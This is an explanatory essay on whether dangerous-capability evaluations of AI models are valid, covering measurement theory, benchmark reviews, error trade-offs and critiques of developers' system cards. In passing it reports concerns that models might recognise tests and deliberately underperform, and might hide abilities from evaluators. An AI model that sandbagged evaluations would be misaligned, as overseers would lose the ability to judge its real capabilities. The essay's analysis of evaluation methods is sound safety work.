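# Validity of dangerous-capability evaluations for AI models

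## What these evaluations are and what makes one valid

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these evaluations concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Companies run them before releasing a new model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. The results help companies decide whether to release the model and with what protections. That decision relies on an inference from the model's score to what it could do when a stranger uses it, and the inference can be wrong even when the testers have marked every answer correctly. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports that inference.

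### Why developers and governments test for danger

Useful and dangerous skills overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, points out that a model able to write working software can also write malicious software, and a model that summarises research papers for a student can summarise them for somebody planning an attack. A model may gain dangerous abilities along with ordinary competence in biology or programming, even if its developer did not intend it to, so somebody has to test for them.

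Many large developers have written down in advance how they will respond to evaluation results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes their policies as nested if-then commitments: if a model's tested ability crosses a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards it specified beforehand. Crossing a low threshold might limit access to verified users, while crossing a high one might rule out public release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model because of its cyber abilities. Governments use test results too. The EU's AI Act lists benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring method, among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and the developers of those models have extra legal duties.

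In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how far to rely on such tests for decisions of this size as an unanswered question.

### Four kinds of test

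The least expensive kind of evaluation is the question set, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions and a computer marks the answers. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research skills, and a harmless item might require the model to interpret a figure. Anyone can repeat such a test, and it covers a wide range of material. But it resembles an exam much more than misuse, in which a person would try things, fail and ask the model again.

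Tasks for AI agents test a capability more directly than question sets do, because the agent has to carry out the job instead of answering questions about how it works. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps without a person directing each one. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers hide a string of characters in a practice computer system, and the agent scores only if it recovers the string.

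In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. A biologist might ask the model to help plan an ordinary experiment and judge whether it can tell a promising idea from a poor one. Experts can follow up on a surprising answer, unlike a fixed list of questions, but the outcome depends on who they are, what instructions they get and which tools the model has. A session that finds no problem also proves little, since a red team with limited access or resources can easily overlook one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that red-teamers tend to stop once harmful content appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

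Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with a model and without it. Suppose fifty people who have never repaired a bicycle each get a broken gear and an afternoon to fix it. Half may use the model, and the rest have only a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the groups in how many gears they fix. Zhang describes a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. That is a large effect on knowledge tasks, but the study did not test whether the models made novices four times as likely to succeed at building a weapon.

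### What "valid" means

Psychologists faced this kind of added step long before language models existed, because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. The main novelty in its report was the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out to explain the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which is still the usual starting point. They define a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance.

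Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the only aim is to predict sweating, that figure and a description of the study are enough. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that X also correlates at .45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results would make anxiety look like a good explanation and ambition a poor one. Support for a construct such as anxiety comes from a whole pattern of findings that rival explanations account for badly. They therefore write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences,"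 which in this example is the inference from a student's score on X to proneness to anxiety.

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he wrote that validity is a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. A test that is valid for one use may therefore be invalid for another.

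A driving-theory test might consist of forty multiple-choice questions on a screen. An examiner could take a pass to mean that the person can answer questions like these, knows the rules of the road, or will drive safely. The score is the same in each case, but it gives less support to each successive interpretation. The table shows what the main terms mean for this test and for a test of a model's knowledge of biology.

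| Term | What it concerns | Driving-theory test | Biology test for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Whether the questions cover the subject | Forty questions on road signs and none on right of way would leave a gap | Questions on reading papers and none on failed experiments would leave a gap |
| Criterion validity | Whether the score agrees with, or predicts, an outcome that people already trust | High scorers pass the road test more often | Models with high scores also help people more in an uplift study |
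| Construct validity | Whether the score reflects the intended ability and nothing else | Knowledge of the rules drives the score, and reading speed does not | Understanding drives the score, and memory of leaked answers does not |
| External validity | Whether the result holds outside the test | The candidate applies the rules at night in heavy traffic | The model is as capable when a real user works with it for weeks |
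| Reliability | Whether repeating the test gives the same result | The candidate gets a similar mark on Tuesday and on Friday | The model gets a similar score on a second run |

Reliability is the easiest of these to check and the easiest to mistake for the others. A good driver who knows the rules of the road but reads English badly might score 15 out of 40 on an English theory test on Tuesday and 15 again on Friday. The scores are consistent, but both understate what she knows about the rules.

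Messick uses the term construct-irrelevant difficulty for cases where something unrelated to the ability being tested makes a test harder. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a candidate has seen the questions beforehand. A third fault, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow for the ability it is meant to measure. All three occur in tests of AI models. A model may know an answer but lose the mark for using the wrong output format, or it may gain the mark because the question was in its training data, which is one form of contamination. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a test's errors all understate a model's ability or all overstate it.

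### Object, claim, evidence

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turn these ideas into a procedure for AI. The evaluator first identifies what the claim is about. This may be a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or a construct, which can't, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then states the claim explicitly, finds or designs the evidence that claim needs, and judges whether the evidence is enough. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

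They illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical model that does well on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers often cite when they announce a model.

The modest claim is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. The test measures this ability directly, but evidence is still needed that the questions cover the fields properly and that the result carries over to other questions in other settings. Experts wrote the questions, which helps with coverage. Nobody had compared the results with those from other multiple-choice science tests, so whether they carry over remains open.

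A stronger claim is that the model can answer scientific questions in general. That ability is also a criterion, but GPQA does not measure it directly, so the claim needs evidence that GPQA scores predict it. The accuracy of human experts on the same questions gives some support. A correlation with real graduate exams would give more, but the paper that introduced GPQA did not include one.

The strongest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. This ability is a construct, so every form of validity applies. The scores should agree with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity) and diverge from measures of other things, such as memorised facts (discriminant validity). Salaudeen and colleagues found that neither had been established. They also note that AI research lacks what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, an explicit map of how constructs relate to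 one another and to what people can observe. Without one, it is hard to say which results would count against the claim.

This approach is attractive because it does not discard tests. A benchmark that provides little evidence about reasoning may still be good evidence for the modest claim. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that people still make the bold claim because users and policymakers care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a mathematics benchmark.

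Messick folded every kind of validity evidence into construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues side with later critics who think this undervalues usefulness. On the critics' view, if a test reliably predicts the outcome that matters, people may use it for that purpose even while they argue about what it measures. That seems right for most product decisions. It mostly doesn't work for dangerous capabilities, because the outcome that matters is an attack, and nobody has a data set of attacks against which to check the scores. Testers can use stand-ins, such as success at a harmless laboratory task, but then they have to argue that the stand-in resembles the real thing. That argument needs a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause the harm and by what steps.

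Salaudeen and colleagues also advise matching the standard of evidence to the harm at stake, with strict conditions and independent replication for high-consequence claims. This is sensible for a claim such as "this system is fit to sort emergency patients". It is less clear how to apply the advice to dangerous-capability evaluations, because "this model is dangerous" and "this model is safe" are both high-consequence claims. A company that demanded strict proof of danger before acting would be assuming the model was safe without similar proof.

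### How existing benchmarks measure up

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made the broadest check of how well test designers follow such principles. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189 articles, and GPT-4o mini reduced those to 522 by screening them against three criteria for relevance. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark's designers claimed to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored them and what they concluded.

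Most articles, 78.2%, defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with several competing meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The questions came entirely from conveniently available data in 12.3% of cases and partly from such data in another 27.0%. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the articles a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

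Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, including what it leaves out, and measure only that phenomenon, for example by testing separately whether a model can handle the answer format. They should choose questions that represent the whole range of the task and be open about the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should check for contamination and keep some questions secret. They should also use proper statistics, study the errors that models make, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid for its purpose. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They find it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, with two reservations: models have probably seen some of the questions, and the inference from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" needs more support.

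A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the articles, and agreement was moderate, at .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little. More importantly, the review covers conference papers and leaves out tests that companies build and publish without peer review, which include many dangerous-capability evaluations. The review therefore doesn't show whether those tests are better or worse than the academic average.

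Another way to test validity is to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In the spirit of convergent and discriminant validity, they asked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more alike than benchmarks for different concepts do. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because they agreed even when they were meant to measure different things. A reasoning benchmark agreed about as well with a benchmark of something else as with another reasoning benchmark. One well-known test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

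Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because designers may reasonably define the same concept differently. These benchmarks also consist of single questions and answers and include no agent tasks. The finding about capabilities is the worrying one for reviewers of dangerous-capability evaluations. Kearns's likely explanation is that a model's size predicts so much of its performance that an apparent "ability" extracted from many scores can be a proxy for size. A rising score on a biology test could likewise reflect a larger model that is better at tests in general. That might still matter for safety, but it would be a different finding from a specific advance in dangerous biology.

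### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluation can miss a real danger (a false negative) or flag one that doesn't exist (a false positive). A driving test makes the same errors when it passes a reckless driver or fails a careful one, and raising the pass mark reduces the first error but increases the second. Moving a capability threshold for AI models also reduces one error and increases the other. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the consequences.

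Missing a danger can do more harm than raising a false alarm, because people may die. A false alarm leads a company to delay a product or add safeguards that get in the way of honest biologists and security researchers, but the company can remove the safeguards when better evidence arrives. Whether it can still correct a missed danger depends on how it released the model. If customers reach the model through the company's servers, the company can tighten filters or cut off access. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may hold a copy, and as Zhang stresses, the company cannot recall the copies.

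Let *p* be the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous, *M* the harm from missing a real danger, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. If safeguards work, adding them leads to less harm on average whenever *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If, for illustration, a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards once the probability of danger passes 1%. So "we could not rule it out" can be a good reason for safeguards even when nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. In practice, these harms are much harder to estimate, and safeguards do not always work.

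False alarms also cause problems, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data, but may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early. An evaluation that flags every new model also gives no information about any of them.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better tests can reduce both. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time, and that giving them more can reduce the number of missed dangers, though with some loss of security.

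The two errors also differ in how easily a test can expose them. One clear success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is ambiguous because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Failures are still some evidence of safety, though, and validity is a matter of degree. A hundred failures by skilled testers with good tools are better evidence than one failure by an amateur. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case, which is the more serious of the two errors.

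## Stating the claim a test is meant to support

A developer that publishes a test result usually wants readers to draw a conclusion from it, such as that its model would not help a novice build a biological weapon. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests checking such a conclusion by asking what the testers measured and what claims that measurement supports.

In Batalis's main example, researchers treat cells, find less of a protein in them afterwards, and report that the treatment suppresses its production. But they measured only the amount of protein, and the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster.

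Tests of AI models leave the same kind of gap between what they measure and the claim they are meant to support. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome, so a multiple-choice score is evidence of something narrower than knowledge. A model's success at spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that it can help a person work out why a real experiment failed. Batalis does not fault the tests for this. No single experiment answers every question, and knowing what a test did not measure helps researchers choose the next one.

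### The links between a harm and a decision

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the second question takes longer to answer because the score is one of many steps. The developer starts with a harm and an actor who might cause it. It identifies a bottleneck, which is whatever stops that actor today, and an ability that would remove the bottleneck if a model had it. Then it chooses a test for that ability, obtains a score, compares the score with a threshold and makes a decision. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct all of these steps from the model report, often called a system card, that the developer publishes with the model.

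OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains enough information to try stating the claim behind one of its tests. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, distinguishes two levels of biological danger. The High level concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and the Critical level concerns an expert pursuing a new one. The table covers one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level. Its entries come from different parts of the card, and the bottleneck shown is the closest match among the five that OpenAI lists.

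| Link | What the developer has to state | OpenAI's cell-entry test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The outcome it wants to prevent | Severe harm from a new pathogen |
| Actor | Who might cause it | An expert |
| Bottleneck | What stops that actor now | The difficulty of biological design |
| Ability | What a model would have to do to remove the bottleneck | Turn structural biology and published research into numerical predictions |
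| Test | The task that stands in for the ability | Predict unpublished results from an academic experiment on how bat coronaviruses enter cells |
| Score | The result, and for which version of the model | 0.42, or 0.45 for a version that does not refuse requests |
| Threshold | The score that would cause concern, and why | 0.75, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
| Decision | What the developer does as a result | Keep the safeguards for the High level and start preparing for the Critical one |

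A mistake near the top of this table spoils everything below it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, explains the upper links with the metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, equipment and access, and AI can add missing rungs. A model might explain uranium enrichment very well, but it can't supply centrifuges, so it adds little for a lone amateur but perhaps a good deal for a state that already has a nuclear industry. A claim that a model is dangerous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the actor.

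Developers can also pick the wrong bottleneck. Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI companies' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons stress that an attacker needs hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and Ho and Berg found that the tests hardly addressed either. If the sceptics are right, a model could get full marks and still add little to the risk. Ho and Berg aren't sure the sceptics are right, partly because quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

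In one of two biology tests that OpenAI retired in 2026, the model designed DNA sequences, and other computer models scored them by predicting how strongly they would bind to certain proteins. OpenAI worried that it would become hard to tell whether a higher score meant the model had become better at biology or better at imitating the scoring models' mistakes.

In the other retired test, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to find those that would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one would, but some interim versions found out. If OpenAI counted the sets that the model got exactly right, this was a serious leak, because choosing one protein at random would then score about 20%, and the threshold was 30%. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor. When a newer model does worse than random picking, something other than its knowledge of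 biochemistry is probably limiting its score.

The last link, from threshold to decision, depends on the release's safeguards and access rules as well as on the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everybody, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations must apply for Mythos. A safety claim therefore has to specify which release it covers. CSIS also recommends that evaluators ask whether the ability helps defenders, which could change a decision about cyber tools in particular.

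### Why ruling out takes more assumptions

A test can be meant to rule an ability in, by showing that a model has it, or to rule it out, by showing that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure sets no upper bound. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. After another team built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

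Ruling an ability in also requires assumptions. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, testers can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from that set. Real attacks don't come from the set, so a success proves that the model can do the tested task, but testers still need to argue that it has a dangerous ability.

Ruling out needs a longer one. As Barnett and Thiergart explain in *Declare and Justify* (2024), developers usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they treat it as safe to release. Three things have to be true for that to work:

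- The list of threats is complete, including routes that the evaluators did not think of but an attacker might.
- The proxy tasks are good ones, so that a model which fails them would also fail at the real thing.
- The evaluators got the best out of the model. The usual word for this is elicitation, and it covers prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training.

These three assumptions must all hold. If a developer is 90% confident in each and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 73% confident in all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That leaves about a 27% chance that the failed tests don't support the conclusion drawn from them. This is not the chance that the model is dangerous, since a model can be harmless even if its evaluators were careless.

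Let *D* be success at the dangerous task and *P* success at the proxy. To rule out *D* when a model fails the proxy, the developer must assume *D* → *P*, meaning that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. To infer *D* when a model passes the proxy, the developer must assume the converse, *P* → *D*, meaning that success at the proxy is sufficient.

Few tests are good for both ruling out a dangerous capability and ruling one in. A textbook quiz may be quite good for ruling out, because a model that fails it is unlikely to guide anybody through harder work, but passing it proves little. A long practical task is better for ruling in, but a model that fails it might still help an attacker by some easier route. Ho and Berg make a similar observation about biology benchmarks, that a poor score is reassuring but a good score is highly ambiguous. A quiz therefore becomes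 useless as models improve, because it can't rule anything out once every model passes.

To rule out misuse, evaluators need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, but they don't need to find the limit of what it could ever do. They can have real advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it specifically for the dangerous task. If they still can't get the model to do the task, an attacker without those advantages will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds at all within the current approach, but their own analysis allows for this weaker claim.

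This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. It is also much larger against amateurs than against states, whose best abilities are classified. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fall short on elicitation, so they are describing what evaluators could do in principle.

The argument is much weaker for an AI system acting on its own, because beating human attackers is no longer enough. The system might use abilities that no evaluator found, take a route that no human would, or deliberately do badly on the test.

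Developers also use today's results to reassure people about the next model, which requires further assumptions. They plan to watch for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know of no rigorous way to show that the precursors must come first, or that the gap will be long enough for a test to fall within it. A company that tests at fixed intervals assumes that the gap is longer than the interval.

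Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers be required to publish these assumptions with a justification for each, leaving out anything that would alert attackers to new threats, and that independent experts review them. Regulators could then halt development if the justifications were inadequate. The publication requirement could be adopted without the halt. It takes little effort and would help any reviewer. The halt is far more drastic, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so applying it strictly would stop a lot of development whatever the tests found. People who think the risks are extreme may welcome that, but it is much more a policy about AI development than a standard for tests.

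### A threshold of 125%

In Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, the score and the threshold for one test don't seem to fit together. The test was a trial of how much the model helped people with written work on acquiring bioweapons. People with only the internet scored 25%, which served as the baseline for comparison. Anthropic then set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline, which, as Ho and Berg noticed, comes to 125%.

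This could make sense if the scale ran past 100%, but Anthropic did not give the scale. If it stopped at 100%, the largest possible multiple would be 100 / 25 = 4. Even a group that got a perfect score with the model's help would then have been below the threshold, so a result below the threshold would not have been evidence that the danger was absent.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 0.8 for "raw uplift", and Ho and Berg had to guess how it related to the fivefold figure. Their best guess was the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with the model, which gives (125 − 25) / 125 = 0.8. They would have found the difference alone more natural, but then the group with the model would have needed to score 25% plus 80 points, or 105%, which is also above the maximum on an ordinary scale.

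Even when the scale is clear, a multiple is an awkward threshold because it depends heavily on who is in the comparison group. On a scale that ends at 100%, a fivefold increase is possible only if the baseline is 20% or less. Recruiting slightly more able people for the internet-only group could raise the baseline above 20% and make the threshold impossible to meet, with no change in the model.

Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme either. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but it's hard to see how knowing a test's maximum score would. In Anthropic's defence, outsiders could spot the puzzle only because it had published a threshold, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear thresholds for their individual biology tests.

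### Strong scores without an explanation

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, called the threshold for this trial absurd. He made the remark in 2025 as part of a broader criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three published test results to support the claim that their models were not too dangerous. But the models often did well on these tests, and the companies mostly did not explain why such results indicated safety.

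OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. It considered the first nearly saturated, meaning scores were becoming too high to be informative, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but not there yet. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what score would have changed it. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities, and the figures it shared came from six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, was below its thresholds for biology, but mostly left out what the thresholds meant and which tests it relied on.

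The cyber results had similar gaps. One OpenAI system solved 70% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but OpenAI maintained that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at them, without giving a figure for sufficient success. Google DeepMind's cyber scores, by contrast, were low enough to suggest safety even without a stated threshold.

Stein-Perlman's complaint is about the missing link between score and threshold, and none of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman asked the company to explain how it interprets each result and what result would change its mind, which would take little effort.

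One reply is that the companies acted as if the strong scores might mean danger. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, saying it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Later in 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified. The tests made it plausible that amateurs could build bioweapons with the model's help, though they didn't provide strong evidence of it. That can be enough to justify precautions when missing a real danger is so much worse than raising a false alarm.

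This is a good reply for the models that got the extra safeguards, but not for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without them based on thresholds it had mostly not explained. A company can justify adding safeguards by arguing only that danger is possible, but if it leaves them off, it is ruling that danger out and should give readers the longer argument this requires.

A developer could also reply that strong scores on written tests exaggerate the danger because the real obstacles are physical. That may well be true, but the safety claim then depends on this argument, so it belongs in the model report, with the evidence for it.

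### How the model reports of late 2026 argue

Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much change what companies did. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a fairly strong counterexample. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, OpenAI had updated its assessment, stating in *Path to Astra* that the model meets the Critical level.

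Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Astra got full marks on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also had the model attack a browser and an operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

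That is very good evidence about one browser and one operating system, but the first condition refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise. The external evidence was more mixed. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was probably right not to wait for more evidence, given the consequences of being wrong. But a reviewer should record the Critical rating as a judgement based on strong examples, because the tests did not measure everything the definition describes.

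On biology, OpenAI now answers much of the 2025 complaint. For the newer Critical-level tests in the Astra card, it explains why the task is only a stand-in for something dangerous, gives an "indicative threshold" and describes where the number came from. It admits that these thresholds are difficult to set. But OpenAI explains only why a model that predicted cell entry well would have an ability relevant to safety. To rule out the danger from a low score, it would need to show that an expert could not get dangerous help from a model that does badly at this task. The views of 14 experts on where to set the threshold don't show this.

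OpenAI's most recent report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), groups the biology tests by whether OpenAI used them to assess the High level, used them to assess the Critical level, or included them only for information. Readers can therefore tell which results are meant to support the conclusion. Several of the new tests are explicitly tentative. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, and 21 results could hardly support a strong conclusion.

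OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident, and worries that the model may be recognising the tests and holding back. The scores alone can't show whether the model was trying.

Anthropic's argument relies more on the bottleneck. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It places the model below the next threshold, for novel weapons, because rare expert talent is the limiting factor there and the model can't functionally replace it. Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty". Because the actor and the bottleneck are both clear, a critic can question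 specific parts of the claim, such as whether "replace" is the right test. A model that made each scarce expert twice as productive would ease the same shortage without replacing anyone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to what Barnett and Thiergart proposed. In it, Anthropic uses numbered claims to argue that there is a low risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Claim 7 is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is nearly word for word an assumption that developers used to leave unstated. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. After several disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber tests, it raised its estimate of the catastrophe risk from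 "very low" to "low".

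## Written tests of biological and chemical knowledge

Much of the evidence about what AI models know of dangerous biology comes from written tests. These tests are quick to run, and Ho and Berg point out that they are the only biology evaluations that let readers easily compare models across companies and over time. How much a high score matters depends on what else laboratory work requires, so reviewers with no laboratory experience need a rough idea of those requirements first.

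### What laboratory work takes

Baking sourdough bread takes the same kinds of knowledge as laboratory biology. The recipe is explicit knowledge, written down for anyone to read. An experienced baker also knows much that recipes leave out. She knows that the rising times in a certain book assume a warm kitchen, and would tell you if you asked. She can also feel when the dough is ready, which she might struggle to put into words. Besides knowledge, baking requires equipment such as an oven.

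Ho and Berg describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily put into words, and warn that definitions vary. They use the term "somatic tacit knowledge" for the kind people acquire through physical practice, such as a baker's sense of touch.

Test designers use "tacit" more loosely. One of OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has questions on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes these as questions that an outsider could answer only by tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers or by knowing people in the field. The baker's remark about warm kitchens would qualify, but her sense of touch would not, because a multiple-choice option can contain only what people can put into words. A high score therefore shows that a model knows hard-to-find facts. It is not evidence that a beginner could do the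 work with the model's advice.

Equipment and materials are a separate obstacle. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that making synthetic viruses takes well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire discreetly. A written test might cover how to plan for this, but someone with a good plan would still have to set up the laboratory.

### Where the questions come from

Ho and Berg found that three public benchmarks dominated the biology sections of model reports in 2025: WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

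The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its designers wanted to help researchers develop "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A broad set of factual questions is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a weak measure of practical ability. Ho and Berg think many of the questions read like a science quiz.

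LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to real work. It covers tasks that a biologist might give a research assistant, such as manipulating DNA sequences, but FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. For the part called ProtocolQA, the designers inserted errors into published protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for the model to find. Ho and Berg object that these artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

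This second objection makes both high and low scores less informative. A model might score high by remembering the published protocol and noticing the difference. A model that scores low because it misses planted errors might still be a useful guide for somebody who has the right instructions. OpenAI has converted 108 of the questions to a short-answer format, in which the model reads the altered protocol and its disappointing result and has to write how to fix the procedure. That makes the test harder and more realistic, but the original protocols are still public.

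VCT comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The questions describe practical problems in virology experiments, often with an image, and SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to look up. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative than the other two benchmarks because it targets unwritten knowledge that would be relevant to making animal viruses.

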